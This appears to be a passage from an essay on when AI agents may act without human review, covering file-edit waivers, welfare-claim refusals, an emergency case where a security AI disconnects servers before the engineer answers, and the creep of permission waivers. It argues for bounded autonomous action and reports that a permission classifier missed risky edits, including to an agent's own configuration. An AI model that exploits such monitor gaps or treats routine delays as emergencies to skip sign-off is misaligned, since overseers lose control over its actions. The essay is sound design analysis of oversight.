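Suppose an agent wants to correct a table in a draft report in its user's own folder, and the software keeps every earlier version. A wrong edit would take a few minutes to fix, so a few clean audits would justify skipping the oversight step. *PegasusAI Studio* already exempts edits like this. Its developers want evidence that agents can work reliably without human correction before letting agents do more, such as resubmitting a failed computation.

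A waiver for file edits should depend on where the file is and whether a backup exists, because some edits, such as changes to the agent's own configuration, are dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found that Anthropic's classifier missed many risky actions because it did not monitor file edits.

Refusals of welfare claims are much harder to exempt from oversight. Suppose a benefits office refuses 2,000 claims a month on its software's advice, audits 300 of the refusals and overturns none. Up to 1% of refusals could still be wrong, which is 20 people a month, and paying them later wouldn't reverse an eviction. Mistaken refusals are also harder to discover than mistaken payments, because people who are wrongly paid stay in the office's records, while people who are wrongly refused may give up. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025)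 describes this as a general problem with decisions that screen people in or out.

A review can catch mistakes even in the refusals that seem best suited to a waiver, those that follow from simple arithmetic, such as an income above the legal limit. The office might think such a review "utterly useless", in the words of *Polkey*, but the claimant may have entered a yearly income in the box for monthly income, and a caseworker who called them would find out. The office has a much stronger case for waiving the review of approvals, where delay hurts the claimant.

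### When waiting causes the harm

Suppose an AI system guards the manufacturer's computer network. At three in the morning, it detects what looks like ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) spreading between servers. It can disconnect the servers at once or wait 20 minutes for the engineer on call. Waiting will cost $200,000 if the attack is real, and disconnecting will cost $30,000 in lost production if it is a false alarm.

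Disconnecting them immediately is better on average if the chance of a real attack is above about 13%. At 30%, the engineer would likely conclude that it is probably a false alarm, but the system should still act without waiting for the review. The reason to skip the review is that the engineer's answer, though possibly valuable, would arrive too late. This argument doesn't depend on predicted futility.

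An emergency therefore needs different conditions. The company should decide in advance what counts as an emergency and limit the system to holding actions, such as disconnecting servers but not wiping them. The system should alert the engineer as it acts, and the engineer should be able to reverse what it did. Someone should check every case afterward, as a judge can when police enter without knocking under *Richards*. A clean audit record isn't essential, because the case for skipping review in an emergency doesn't depend on the review being useless.

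The danger is that ordinary delays start to count as emergencies. The supplier agent loses a discount if it waits until five, but the company accepted that cost when it required a sign-off. Fraudsters also like to create urgency, often by demanding payment today. If emergencies are frequent, the company may do better to pay for an engineer who can answer in two minutes.

### Too many reviews or too many waivers

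Someone could object that these conditions are too strict, because if the company reviews everything, people will have less attention for the dangerous actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action of agents doing long tasks, and would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Taneja and Weber warn that users eventually turn off a control that interrupts them constantly. In one of their tests, an agent triggered 170 interruptions while using 53 add-on skills. Letting ordinary commands through would have reduced that to 25.

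This is a good argument against an absolute ban on waivers, though Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts.

The opposite objection is that waivers tend to grow. The share of Anthropic's users with rules exempting commands was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Each extension may look like a small change from the last. A director who has exempted payments under $200 without problems will find it easy to approve a limit of $300, although the audits covered only the smaller payments.

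The same figures support the first objection, because users probably wrote such broad rules to escape the constant prompts. A company that refuses every waiver may end up with informal ones that nobody has tested. A company that grants official waivers can slow their growth by treating each higher limit as a new class that needs its own audits. Anthropic's tool now suspends its users' broadest rules while the classifier is running, so they apply again as soon as the user switches back to manual approval. If the rules expired instead, users would have to decide whether they still wanted them.
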